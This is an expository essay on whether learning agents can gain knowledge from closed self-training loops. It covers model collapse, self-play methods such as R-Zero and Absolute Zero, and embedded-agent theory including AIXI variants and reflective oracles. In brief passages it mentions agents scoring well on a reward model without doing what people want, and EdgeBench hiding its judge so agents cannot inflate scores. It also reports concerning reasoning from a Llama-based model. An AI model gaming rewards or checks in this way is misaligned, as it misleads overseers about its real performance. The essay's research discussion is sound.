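AlphaZero's knowledge of chess seems to grow from the agent's own rules alone only if those rules include the rules of chess. When it plans, it uses a built-in simulator to find the legal moves, the position after each one and the result of any finished game. If the agent includes the network, the planning program and the simulator, training needs nothing from outside. If the agent is only the network, the simulator is part of the environment and supplies it with positions and results. As with the clerk and the sheet of paper, the same events can count as thinking or as learning from the environment.

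MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, makes the second description more natural. It plans without a simulator by turning the current position into a list of numbers and using a learned function to predict how the list will change after each move in its search. Other learned functions estimate which moves are promising and who is likely to win. The search can include illegal moves, but MuZero learns to ignore them because they never occur in its games. It matched AlphaZero at chess and the Japanese game of shogi, did slightly better at Go, and learned to play 57 Atari video games.

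MuZero still needed an environment that followed the rules. Whenever it made a real move, a simulator supplied the legal moves, updated the board and scored the game when it ended. MuZero had access to the rules only through their effects on these games.

Wherever you draw the boundary, the two programs differ in how they handle a rule change. Suppose the organizer makes stalemate a win without telling anyone, and both programs continue to train on their tournament games. MuZero can learn the new rule from the results, whereas AlphaZero's lookahead will keep scoring every stalemate as a draw until someone edits its simulator.

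But even MuZero can't have learned much from its environment about which rules apply. If the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, a learner that starts out unsure of them can gain at most about that much information by discovering them. Everything else in MuZero's network must be either a consequence of the rules or an accident of its training.

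## What happens when a learner is fed only its own output

AlphaZero trained only against itself, but the rules of the game, not its network, determined who won. To see what can happen without any outside check, suppose the counting agent has no coin and learns from its own predictions instead. It starts at (1, 1) with an estimate of 0.5, so a random number generator produces heads with probability 0.5. If the result is heads, the agent moves to (2, 1), and the next result is heads with probability 2/3.

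This is a closed loop, meaning that the learner and its internal randomness generate everything it learns from. Mathematicians call this particular loop a Pólya urn. The urn starts with one white ball and one black ball. You draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat.

On average, the agent's estimate does not change, as with a real coin. Each new toss makes up a smaller share of the total, so the estimate eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1.

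The agent grows as certain as if it had been watching a real coin. After 1,000 tosses, the standard deviation of its beliefs is at most 0.016. But if the real coin has a bias of 0.7 and the agent never tosses it, the expected squared error of the agent's estimate rises from 0.04 to 0.109 after ten tosses it generates itself, and eventually to about 0.123. That limit is the original 0.04 plus 1/12, the variance of a number picked uniformly between 0 and 1. A hundred real tosses would have reduced the error to about 0.002.

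The agent can't discover the problem by studying its tosses. Each sequence occurs with the probability that the agent's prior gave it, and by de Finetti's theorem, a real coin whose bias someone has picked at random would give each sequence the same probability. The agent's opinions also converge, as it expected.

This is a hard case for the view that the learning rule is enough, because the agent applies its rule perfectly and only a comparison with the coin shows that anything is wrong. A Bayesian who knew where the tosses came from would avoid the error by ignoring them and keeping its estimate at 0.5. But it could do so only because it knew something about its own situation, and it still wouldn't learn anything about the coin.

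### Applying the inequality to a loop

The counting agent fails for a reason that applies to every closed loop. Let W be something outside the loop, such as a coin's bias. Let Zₜ be the learner's state at round t, and let Dₜ be the training data it generates from that state. Then

I(W; Zₜ, Dₜ) = I(W; Zₜ) + I(W; Dₜ | Zₜ).

The last term is what the data reveal about W to someone who already knows the learner's state. It is zero, because the data come only from that state and from random numbers that have nothing to do with W. The learner's next state comes from its current state, the data and perhaps more random numbers, so by the data processing inequality

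I(W; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(W; Zₜ, Dₜ) = I(W; Zₜ).

The learner's information about W therefore can't rise from one round to the next, whatever the training method. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation for language models that train on their own output. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) derives the same limit for a learner that builds each new state only from its latest generated data.

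Suppose the counting agent sees one toss of a real coin, whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and then updates only on its own output indefinitely. After the real toss, its state contains about 0.28 bits of information about the bias. As the agent adds invented tosses to the same two counts, the result of the real toss becomes harder to recover, and the information falls towards 0.09 bits. The expected squared error doubles, from 0.056 to 0.111. Keeping a separate record of the real toss would have prevented the loss of information, but the agent still wouldn't have gained any.

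Li and colleagues predict that a closed loop will lead to collapse. This goes further than the inequality, which also allows the learner's information to stay the same. They argue that in practice, limited samples and imperfect training usually reduce that information.

They also give a bound for loops that receive an outside signal S:

I(W; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(W; Zₜ) + I(W; S | Zₜ).

The learner can gain at most the information about W that the signal adds to what its state already contains. Random generation can still be useful because it produces a variety of attempts, and the signal can be used to choose between them.

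### How a closed loop loses variety

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy in generative models trained repeatedly on their own output. Suppose a model uses 1,000 different words equally often. It generates a random sample of 1,000 words, and its next version uses each word as often as it appeared in that sample. About 37% of the words won't appear in the sample, so neither the next version nor any later one will use them.

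The counting agent avoids the most extreme form of this because it never discards its old counts. Suppose it instead set its estimate in each round to the proportion of heads in the latest 100 tosses it generated. Sooner or later it would get 100 heads or 100 tails and be stuck at 1 or 0. If it starts from 0.5, the two outcomes are equally likely, so its expected squared error against the coin's bias of 0.7 would eventually be 0.29, more than twice that of the agent that keeps its counts.

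In *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (Chen, 2025), each round of training mixes the model's own samples with a share λ of samples from an "entropy reservoir", which can be any sufficiently varied source. If λ is zero, the number of samples limits how varied the model can remain. A thousand samples contain at most 1,000 different texts, so their entropy is at most about 10 bits. If λ stays above zero and each round is accurate enough, the entropy never falls below a fixed level.

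Chen's proof assumes a kind of smoothness that ordinary Shannon entropy lacks when some outcomes have probabilities close to zero, as they do in a collapsing model. Chen's experiments are probably better evidence than the theorem. They repeatedly trained distilgpt2, a small language model, on text it had generated. When the model picked its words partly at random, its text kept some variety, but the model became much worse at predicting real text. Mixing in 10% real text largely prevented both the loss of variety and the decline in prediction.

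A reservoir doesn't have to contain any information about the target, and Chen counts even a uniform distribution as one. If a fixed share of the counting agent's tosses came from a fair coin, its estimate would settle at 0.5 whatever the bias of the coin it was supposed to learn. It would keep predicting both heads and tails, but for a coin of bias 0.7 its squared error would be 0.04, the same as at the start.

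Real data help, but self-generated data can dilute them. Suppose one toss in ten comes from the coin of bias 0.7, the agent generates the rest, and it can't tell which are which. After 1,000 tosses, about 100 of them real, its expected estimate of the bias is only 0.59, compared with 0.696 from the 100 real tosses alone.

The share of real data can even shrink towards zero, as Zenil and colleagues point out, provided it doesn't shrink too fast. Ignoring sampling error, suppose real data make up 1/2 of the first round's mixture, 1/3 of the second's, 1/4 of the third's and so on. Only 1% of the model's original error will remain after 99 rounds, and the error will keep shrinking towards zero. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, more than half of the error will always remain.

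### Schaul's case for closed systems

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, is much more optimistic. Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, imagines a system with no inputs or outputs and an agent inside it. An observer outside judges how well the agent is doing but can't send those judgements in. He argues that the agent can master any desired capability if it meets three conditions:

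- its feedback is informative and matches what the observer wants;
- its experience covers a broad enough range of situations;
- it has enough capacity and resources.

His closed system is broader than a closed loop because it can contain more than the learner. In his main example, the observer wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The system contains an agent, a program that checks proofs, a collection of unproved statements and a growing list of lemmas, smaller results that may help prove larger ones. The agent earns a point for each new proof that passes the check. It might learn to break hard theorems into useful lemmas and eventually prove the hypothesis.

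This argument depends mainly on the feedback condition. The self-fed counting agent has no feedback in Schaul's sense, because it has no way to determine whether a change in its estimate is an improvement. An engineer could add a score that is higher for estimates near 0.7, but would first have to know the coin's bias. The system would then contain that information from the start, and the agent would only be extracting it from the score.

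In mathematics, the rules of logic determine which proofs are valid, so a programmer can write a proof checker without knowing whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Schaul acknowledges that this avoids most of the difficulty with feedback, so mathematics isn't a typical example.

He focuses on systems that learn through language, and he thinks no current way of training language models gives them good enough feedback to learn on their own. Predicting the next word isn't close enough to what people want from a model. Human preferences are close enough, but they come from outside the system. Engineers can train a reward model to imitate those preferences, but an agent may find ways to score well without doing what people want. An agent that uses feedback to correct its behaviour can't use the same feedback to correct errors in the feedback.

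Schaul proposes that the agent play many "language games", such as debates and negotiations, each with its own rules and scores. It's easier to write a reliable score for one narrow game than for everything an observer might care about. A critic would then only have to judge which games do more good than harm, and could wait until the agent had played them for a while. But the critic would still have to know what the observer wants.

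He compares his system to a circle of philosophers who talk undisturbed for thousands of years. Neither the philosophers nor a logical inductor could work out how a coin landed outside the room, so "any desired capability" can't include that.

### Learning from agreement

Without a checker, a model can use agreement among its own answers as feedback. R-Zero, a training method introduced in 2025, gives one model the job of writing questions and another the job of solving them. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If a fraction p of the answers agree with it, the question writer's reward is

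1 − 2|p − ½|,

before a penalty for repetitive questions. The reward is highest when half the answers agree and zero when all of them do, so it favours questions that the solver finds difficult.

Majority voting can improve a solver's accuracy. Suppose a test has ten questions with two possible answers each. The solver has a 60% chance of getting each of the first six right and a 40% chance for each of the other four, so its average score is 52%. If it answers each question nine times, the majority answer will be right about 73% of the time on the first six and 27% on the others. Repeatedly training the solver to give the majority answer will push these figures towards 100% and 0%, and its score will approach 60%.

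The learner has gained eight percentage points without any information from outside. On six of the questions, its weights already favoured the right answer, and anyone could have found it by sampling many times. Training enabled the learner to give that answer on the first attempt. The data processing inequality allows this because it limits the information in the learner's whole state, and a single answer may reveal only part of that information.

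The same process explains why the gains stop. The solver can't get past 60% this way, because its majority answer to each of the last four questions is now always wrong. Before training, eight attempts at one of those questions had a 98% chance of producing at least one right answer, but now they have no chance.

The inequality is less informative about how far a closed loop could go in mathematics. The answer to a fixed problem doesn't vary, so nothing has mutual information with it, as in the multiplication of crates and bolts. Li et al. and Wang et al. treat the learner's target as a random variable, which makes sense for a target such as the examiner's choice of problems. But the inequality doesn't limit how many theorems a learner with a reliable built-in proof checker could prove. A learner that relies on majority voting has a ceiling because voting is an unreliable check.

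### A judge that drifts

A model can also judge its own work. Li and colleagues trained a judge to decide whether another model's responses met a user's requirements, such as being concise. In one version, the judge had to infer the requirements from the conversation, and each round of training used the judge's own earlier judgements.

The responses stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer in every round until it rejected nearly all of them. Its criticisms seemed plausible each time, so nothing within the loop revealed that its standards had changed.

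Li and colleagues say the inequality predicts exactly this. The observation is consistent with it, because a judge that rejects everything gives no information about which responses are good. But a judge that accepted everything would be just as uninformative, so the inequality doesn't explain why this judge became stricter. The observation also comes from unfinished work, and they report no figures for it.

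Li and colleagues describe a system from Anthropic in which one agent proposes solutions and a separate evaluator, which doesn't adapt to that agent, judges them. They report that this worked much better than having one model do both jobs. Keeping the judge fixed stops it from drifting, but it can still be consistently wrong. For example, if a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 and someone misreports one tail in ten as a head, an agent that estimates the probability by counting heads will eventually settle on 0.73.

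### Letting Python check the answers

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts a model as self-improving even if it uses teachers, automatic checkers or other outside components, as long as the process runs without continuous human supervision. Many "self-improving" systems therefore don't learn only from their own output.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a language model to set itself programming problems. In one type of problem, the training goes like this:

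1. The model writes a short program and chooses an input for it.
2. A Python executor, which is software that runs programs, runs it and records the output.
3. The model, given only the program and the input, tries several times to predict the output.
4. The executor checks the predictions, and the model earns a reward for each correct one.
5. The model also earns a reward for setting the problem, equal to the fraction of wrong predictions. If all the predictions are right or all are wrong, this reward is zero.

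In the other two types, the model has to find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits given examples.

Zhao and colleagues report that this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score by 10.9 percentage points. A version specialized in code improved by 15.2 points. Across coding and mathematics, their method scored an average of 1.8 points higher than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems.

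The model had already learned from a large amount of human text and code before the training that the paper's subtitle describes as using "zero data". The executor gave it feedback on what programs do, but not on how to solve the mathematics problems in the tests. Much of the improvement in mathematics therefore probably came from making better use of what it already knew. Larger models also gained more. Code models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points across coding and mathematics.

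The executor checks only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it. A version based on another model, Llama-3.1-8B, occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found concerning. They called one example an "uh-oh moment" and recommended more work on safety.

You could count the executor as part of the agent, as with AlphaZero's simulator. Either way, training depends on the model being unable to change how Python runs a program, even when it is confident in a wrong prediction.

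### Fifteen rounds of self-training

Wang and colleagues compared six self-training methods over 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with about 4 billion parameters. In each round, they fitted a much smaller language model to the previous round's questions and answers. They then calculated the "learnable information gain", or how much harder the new round's text was for the small model to predict than the previous round's text. The gain is zero if the two rounds have the same distribution of text.

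In the simplest loop, the gain reached zero at round 3. Accuracy on held-out mathematics problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. The model's solutions also became less varied. The share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6% after the peak, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

This loop may not have been closed, although the result looks like a closed loop running out of information. The paper's main text describes it as an R-Zero run, but according to the appendices it was a simpler loop, built for the study, that checked answers against the known correct ones. The inequality doesn't rule out progress in a loop with such a check, yet this one declined more than any of the others.

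The run that Wang and colleagues list separately as R-Zero peaked at 48.7% in round 9 and fell to 44.3% by round 15. Their run of Absolute Zero, a method designed around an outside check, peaked at 48.3%, also in round 9, and fell to 41.6%. The methods differ in too many ways for these runs to isolate the effect of checking, but nothing in the results suggests that a checker is enough to prevent a decline.

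Schaul's second condition offers a better explanation. A checker can identify correct answers, but it doesn't keep the questions new or the solutions varied. Wang and colleagues argue that once the rounds become alike, the model trains mostly on solutions it was already likely to produce. It then gradually stops producing correct solutions that were less likely.

The information gain measures how new the text is, not whether it is true or useful, so a round of gibberish could score highly. It still worked well as a signal to stop training. Stopping once the gain had stayed below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row gave the six methods an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% after all 15 rounds. Stopping when accuracy on held-out problems no longer improved gave 47.0%, but that requires problems with known answers.

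### Feedback from real tasks

A model can't use a Python executor to find out what is in a company's private records or how an experiment turned out. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, tests how well AI agents learn from environments that can supply this kind of information. It contains 134 tasks in areas including scientific research, software engineering, office work and games, and an agent can work on each task for at least 12 hours.

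The agent can get feedback by running its own tests and simulations as often as it likes, and by submitting its work to a separate judge. It can't see or change the judge's tests or grading criteria, so it can't improve its score just by becoming more satisfied with its own work.

The researchers recorded about 38,000 hours of work by agents using five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Progress on individual tasks was irregular, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs. But when they averaged the scores over all the tasks, the results closely followed the curve

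S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β),

where S_max is the highest score the agent is heading towards, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there and β controls how steep the curve is. If β is 1, the agent reaches 75% of its maximum after three times t_mid and 90% after nine times. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours also predicted the rest of the 12-hour runs well. Other S-shaped curves fitted almost as closely, so the evidence for this exact formula is weaker than the evidence for the general shape.

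These curves can't show the kind of decline that Wang and colleagues found, because they track each agent's best score so far, which never falls. An agent that learned nothing could also improve its best score by getting lucky over many attempts. The stronger evidence of learning is that agents did better when they worked continuously than when they repeatedly started over. Starting over still gives an agent more chances to get lucky, but the agent loses what it has learned from the environment.

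## Whether an agent can learn a world that contains it

EdgeBench keeps the judge out of the agent's reach, which gives the agent something fixed to learn about. No agent can be separated from the whole world in this way, because its memory and calculations are part of it.

Demski and Garrabrant explain the problem with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he interacts with only through a screen and a controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy, however, is part of the world she is trying to understand. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, and her decisions are among the facts about it.

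Most of the guarantees described so far suit Alexei. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of possible worlds, works out what each one predicts and gradually rules out the wrong ones, but Emmy has trouble with each of these steps.

### What goes wrong for Emmy

Suppose Emmy's memory holds n bits, and the world consists of those n bits and at least one more. The world then has at least 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible states, but her memory has only 2ⁿ, so she can't store a separate description of each state of the world. A complete model would also have to describe the memory that stores it.

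Emmy might still know the right theory of her world. A program can contain a full description of its own code, and the rule of the Game of Life fits in a short table. Demski and Garrabrant accept that a small agent could know the true physics and starting conditions of its world, but it couldn't work out everything that follows from them. To predict tomorrow exactly, Emmy would have to simulate the whole world, including herself running the simulation, and finish before tomorrow came. This matters for learning because a Bayesian needs to know what each hypothesis predicts before she can use evidence to judge it.

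An agent's predictions can change what it is predicting. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road that is still under construction. If the builders look at the map and then build the road somewhere else, no map can be right.

Emmy finds it hard to choose when she knows herself too well. Suppose she can take $5 or $10 and already knows she will take the $5. To work out what she would get by taking the $10, she has to divide by the probability that she takes it, which is zero.

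An agent that reasons by proofs can do even worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that looks for a proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing", and takes the $5 if it finds one. A proof would make the statement true, because the agent would then take the $5 and get $5. "I take the $10" would be false, and in logic a false claim implies anything. By Löb's theorem, a statement is provable if you can prove that a proof of it would make it true. So the proof exists, and an agent that searches for long enough will find it and take the $5.

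Finally, the true world may not be on Emmy's list, in which case realizability fails. For example, the counting agent, under one interpretation, assumes that a coin's bias is either 0.75 or 0.25. If the coin is fair, both answers are wrong. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 80, so the agent favors one of these answers at odds of 3⁸⁰, or about 10³⁸, to 1. If the tossing never stops, heads and tails will each take the lead infinitely often, and the agent will keep swinging between near certainty of one answer and of the other.

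As with expert advice, the agent still predicts almost as well as the better of its two hypotheses. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that without realizability, the agent's probabilities may not match frequencies, its estimates of averages and hidden quantities may be badly wrong, and it may misidentify causes.

### AIXI is not on its own list

Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, is a mathematical version of Alexei. It assigns weights like Solomonoff's to an enormous list of environments and updates those weights as it receives observations and rewards. It chooses the actions with the highest expected long-run reward.

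The list contains every environment that is "lower semicomputable", meaning that a program can approximate the environment's probabilities from below, with estimates that never fall and eventually come as close as you like. This includes every computable environment.

AIXI does not learn a world that contains it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that AIXI's own behaviour is harder to compute than any environment it considers. The environments it considers therefore don't include any that contain a second AIXI, and the first may never learn to predict the second. AIXI also treats its own policy as something outside the world, so it has no hypothesis in which someone modifies it.

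In any world, AIXI predicts almost as well as any computable predictor, so Demski and Garrabrant warn against concluding that it assumes the world is computable. But the proofs that it also acts well require the true environment to be one of the environments it considers.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

An obvious way to put AIXI into its world is to let one distribution predict everything in the history, including its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that generate a whole sequence of action, percept, action, percept and so on, and it uses Solomonoff's weights for them. After a history h and an action a, its probability for the next percept e is

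P(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h, a) × ν(e | h, a),

where the sum is over all hypotheses ν. The weight w(ν | h, a) depends on how well ν predicted the actions as well as the percepts. In ordinary AIXI, only the percepts affect the weights.

Researchers had generally assumed this wouldn't work, but according to Wyeth and Hutter nobody had analysed it in detail. They test it in about the simplest environment possible. The agent chooses 0 or 1 and the percept is a copy of its choice, a pattern a person would spot within a few rounds.

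Joint AIXI can fail to learn a world that contains it. Wyeth and Hutter adapt an earlier theorem to show that, for some sequences of actions, it never settles on the right prediction. For those sequences, the product of the probabilities it gave to all the percepts that occurred shrinks to zero. For ordinary AIXI, the same product stays above a fixed positive number whatever the actions are.

Joint AIXI can fail by assigning probability to there being no next percept. This happens because some of the programs on the list produce the start of a sequence and then nothing more, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than one. For example, if joint AIXI gives 0.6 to the right percept and 0.01 to the wrong one, the other 0.39 is the probability that there is no next percept. Normalizing divides each percept's probability by their total, so the right percept gets 0.6/0.61, or about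 0.98.

Wyeth and Hutter show that a normalized version eventually learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions are. So in the copying environment, the original version fails because it repeatedly gives too much probability to the sequence ending, not because it comes to expect the wrong percept. They doubt that their result extends to environments involving chance, but the question is open.

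The negative result relies on harmful sequences that are uncomputable and that the proof lets an adversary choose. Joint AIXI would choose its own actions, and it might never produce such a sequence. For instance, if the percept is also the reward, the best policy is to choose 1 every time. The history is then all 1s, which joint AIXI learns to predict. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI behaves well in ordinary environments.

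Joint AIXI, like AIXI, has no hypothesis that exactly describes the process producing its actions, so it is hard to prove anything useful about those actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case.

### An oracle for questions about itself

Adding the missing agent to the list doesn't work in a game between two learners. If the first player's best strategy is missing from the second player's list, adding it changes the second player's beliefs, and so perhaps its best strategy, which may now be missing from the first player's list. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised this problem in 1993. To solve it, you need a list that already contains the best strategies for players whose beliefs are based on it.

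Small lists like this exist. Suppose two people play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Each believes the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until somebody defects, and then defect forever. The best reply is a strategy of the same type, such as starting to defect one round before the other player seems likely to. But this list of strategies is tiny and works for one known game.

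Simulation doesn't help with larger lists. If each player runs the other's program to predict it, each simulation starts another, and neither player ever finishes. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a reflective oracle to avoid this regress. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program may be unable to answer. A reflective oracle takes questions of the form "Is the probability that program T outputs heads greater than p?", where T may consult the same oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability equals p, it may answer at random.

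The random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to output heads, and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output tails, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would then always output heads. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs heads with a probability of exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

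A program can use the oracle to predict another program without running it. If the other program outputs heads with probability 0.3, the first can ask whether the probability is above 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.375, halving the possible range each time. Ten questions narrow the range to less than 0.001. If a program might run forever without answering, the oracle divides the probability of that happening among the possible outputs.

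Reflective AIXI is a version of AIXI whose list contains every environment that a program with this oracle can generate. It needs only the same oracle to run, so its list includes worlds that contain it. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this idea to construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best strategies for players with beliefs about that class.

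*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) corrects and extends this work. When Bayesian players know the game they are repeating, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Players who care mostly about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian player has no reason to randomize unless both choices have exactly the same expected value.

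It also seems to conflict with a theorem by John Nachbar, which rules out lists that meet several reasonable-looking conditions at once. One condition is that every randomized strategy on the list has a deterministic stand-in, which only picks actions that the original picks with at least some minimum probability. The oracle's list breaks this condition. It contains a strategy that, in round t, does the opposite of what the oracle predicts for the t-th program. No deterministic program can stand in for this strategy, because the t-th program acts differently from it in round t.

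If the players don't know the game, or even that other players exist, Bayesian planning may not explore enough, so Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling. The agent picks an environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. Over time, the probability that each player is making a nearly best response approaches one.

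### Learning one's own habits

Reflective AIXI can include itself in its model of the world, but it still plans over the whole future. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, an agent whose planning is less demanding. It has one set of beliefs about its environment and another, its self-model, about its own policy. At each step it considers its possible actions and assumes that afterwards it will behave as its self-model predicts. As the agent keeps choosing better actions, its self-model increasingly predicts that it will do so, and its short-term plans come to reflect good long-term behaviour.

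A toy example shows how this works and how it can go wrong. Each day the agent can take 40 cents or walk down a corridor to a second choice, between $1 and nothing. Its self-model is a counting agent that starts at (1, 1), so it expects to make the right second choice half the time and values the corridor at 50 cents. It therefore walks down the corridor and takes the dollar. As it does this each day, its estimate of its own reliability rises to 2/3, then 3/4, and so does the value it gives the corridor. But if the first option is 60 cents instead of 40, the agent takes it every day, never reaches the second choice and never learns that it would have chosen well.

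Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's under certain assumptions, including that Self-AIXI's own policy is on its list of policies. They left open how to construct such a list. Wyeth and colleagues construct one using reflective oracles, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports a similar result.

### When a choice is evidence

Self-AIXI learns about itself and its environment separately, so its actions give it evidence about its own policy but not about anyone else's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this separation. Its embedded Bayesian agents have beliefs about whole universes, each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent updates its weights on these universes after each action and each percept, as in joint AIXI.

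The difference matters when the world contains something similar to the agent. Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. An agent that treats its opponent's choice as independent of its own should defect, because defecting gets it 1 more point whatever the chance that the opponent cooperates.

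Now suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that its opponent is an exact copy of it, which will make the same choice. Otherwise, the opponent cooperates half the time. If the agent considers cooperating, it should expect its opponent to cooperate with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If it considers defecting, the figure is 0.1. Its expected reward is then

- 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if it cooperates;
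- 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 if it defects.

So the agent cooperates, as it does with these rewards whenever it thinks the chance of facing a copy is more than one half. If it had no idea beforehand which choice it would make, learning its own choice would give it about 0.53 bits of information about its opponent's choice, as much as reading a bit that has a 10% chance of being wrong.

This way of choosing is called evidential decision theory. Causal decision theorists object that the agent should consider only the effects of its choice. They conclude that it should defect, because its choice doesn't affect what its opponent does.

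An agent can gain information from its own action without violating the limit on closed loops, because that limit concerns the information in the agent's whole state. Someone who had a full description of the agent, and could work out what it would do, would learn nothing from watching it choose. The agent does learn something, because it is uncertain about its own policy and the action reveals a consequence of code it already had.

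*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses mutual information to measure how closely an agent's beliefs link its own policy π to its environment ν. If the mutual information is zero, the embedded agent behaves just like an ordinary Bayesian one. With Solomonoff's weights, it is always positive. A universe with two unrelated agents, each needing a 1,000-bit program, takes about 2,000 bits to describe, while a universe with two copies of one such agent takes only a little over 1,000 and so gets a far larger weight.

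The paper's convergence theorem requires the agent's mixture to have a grain of truth, meaning that for some fixed positive number c, the mixture gives every history at least c times its probability in the true universe. Under this condition, the agent's predictions of its percepts and its own actions converge to the true probabilities with probability one. The result holds even if the universe contains other agents that are learning about this one.

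To compare possible choices, the agent also needs what the paper calls a grain of uncertainty: it must give every history and action a positive probability so that it never has to divide by zero. But Demski and Garrabrant had already explained why this kind of uncertainty may not be enough. An agent might be sure that it will turn left unless a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits. When it considers turning right, it infers that it would be damaged and expects a bad outcome, so it turns left.

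Such an agent can satisfy the convergence theorem. Suppose there is $5 on the left and $10 on the right, and the agent considers two universes. In one, with weight 0.99, it is healthy, turns left and gets $5. In the other, it is damaged, turns right and gets nothing. A third universe, with a minute weight and random behaviour, can supply the remaining uncertainty. The agent turns left every time and correctly predicts that it will get $5. Everything that happens fits the first universe, so the agent never finds the $10. Convergence guarantees accurate predictions only for the path the agent takes, and the paper's main result about behaviour is similarly limited. Agents in repeated games approach choices that are best according to their own beliefs, but they reach the choices that are in fact best only under further conditions.

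### Leaving part of the world undescribed

All these agents need their list to include the true world, or something that makes almost the same predictions. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel began developing infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to weaken this requirement. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might see. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, without any probabilities for which of them is right. The agent chooses the policy that does best in the worst case within the set.

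For example, an agent might suppose that a coin's chance of heads is always between 0.6 and 0.8, while assuming nothing about how it changes from toss to toss. This hypothesis is true as long as the chance stays in that range, even if it changes in a way that no program could predict. An agent could also suppose that every second bit in a sequence copies the one before, and assume nothing about the other bits. Emmy could use hypotheses like these for the parts of the world she can predict, without modeling the parts that are too complicated for her.

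The drawback is that this makes the agent cautious. The agent with the coin would pay at most 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 on heads, and at most 20 cents for one that pays $1 on tails. If the true average chance of heads is 0.7, it turns down a bet on heads at 65 cents that would earn it 5 cents on average. A wider range of probabilities is more likely to contain the truth but guarantees the agent less. The hypothesis that anything could happen is always true, but it gives the agent no useful guarantee.

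Updating is also more complicated for the agent. To keep its later choices consistent with its original plan, it has to track how well it would have done if it had seen something else, so what it learns depends on what it wants. It still needs a weaker kind of grain of truth, in that at least one of its sets has to contain the real world.

Kosoy extended the approach in 2021 to agents that reason about which computations the physical world is running, including their own. Her original version restricts the agent's goals so that it can never prefer that a computation not happen, which seems wrong if the computation is, say, a mind in pain.

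### What the world has to be like

An agent with a reflective oracle must still assume that its world is on the list of worlds it considers, but the oracle enlarges that list so that it can include worlds with several ideal agents. For the assumption to hold in such a world, every agent has to consult the same oracle, and a program with access to that oracle must be able to generate the rest of the world, including the payoffs.

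Dean Foster and Peyton Young considered what happens when a tiny random amount, drawn from a continuous range, is added to each payoff in matching pennies. Players randomize only if their two choices are exactly equal in value, and the added amounts make an exact tie almost impossible. The players therefore play predictably, and either fail to learn to predict each other or fail to take advantage of what they have learned. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their list cannot include arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to produce exact ties. This answers the mathematical objection well, but it makes their result depend on a precision that no real game has.

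Self-AIXI needs its own policy on one list and its environment on another. The embedded agents need the combination of the two, a universe, on a single list. An ordinary agent's environment would respond to any given action in the same way whatever the agent's prior, but changing an embedded agent's prior may change how it acts, and therefore the true universe it has to learn. The list must contain the right universe whichever agent results. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds one such list with reflective oracles and another with a new device, the "reflective universal inductor", which can predict universes whose inhabitants make their own predictions with the same inductor.

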